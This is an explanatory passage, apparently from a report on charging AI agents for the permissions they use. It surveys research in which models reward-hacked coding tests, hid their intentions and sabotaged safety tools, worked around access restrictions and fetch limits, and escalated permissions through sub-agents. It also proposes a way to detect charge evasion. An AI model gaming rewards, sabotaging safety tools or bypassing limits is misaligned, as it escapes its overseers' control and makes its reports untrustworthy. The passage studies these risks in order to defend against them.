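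Teaching a model good values beforehand may not stop it from gaming the charge. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-20b character training, which aims to instil rules or values, and then trained it on coding tasks with rewards it could hack. They tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking.

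Reward hacking can also lead to other misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which an experimental model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. If training with a flawed charge for authority had a similar effect, the harm could extend well beyond a few uncharged permissions.

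Models also work around restrictions when they aren't charged for permissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found that these actions and two other kinds of unintended action had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

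These cases are close to what an issuer would face, since an agent that meets a refusal or a high price may look for another way to reach the same data. They don't show that a charge would make such workarounds more common. An earlier Anthropic review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, found that models had exploited mistakes in how the company set up their test environments. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If agents facing a charge behave the same way, they will be more likely to use a token someone left within reach than to attack the issuer.

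Such behaviour may be rare in a single response. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses and escalated permissions through sub-agents in under 0.01%. But an agent can produce hundreds of responses in one task. If each response had an independent 0.01% chance of including such behaviour, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of including it at least once. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would see it in about 20 of them.

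A model that sees the charge but isn't trained to minimise it will probably game it only occasionally, mostly when a stray credential or a wrong label makes this easy. The risk is greater for a model trained to minimise the charge, because training can teach it to exploit any gap the developer leaves in the environment. A developer could test for this with a measure outside the reward, such as GitHub's own log of incoming calls. If the agent's bill falls during training while GitHub records more calls that no lease covers, the agent has learned to evade the charge.
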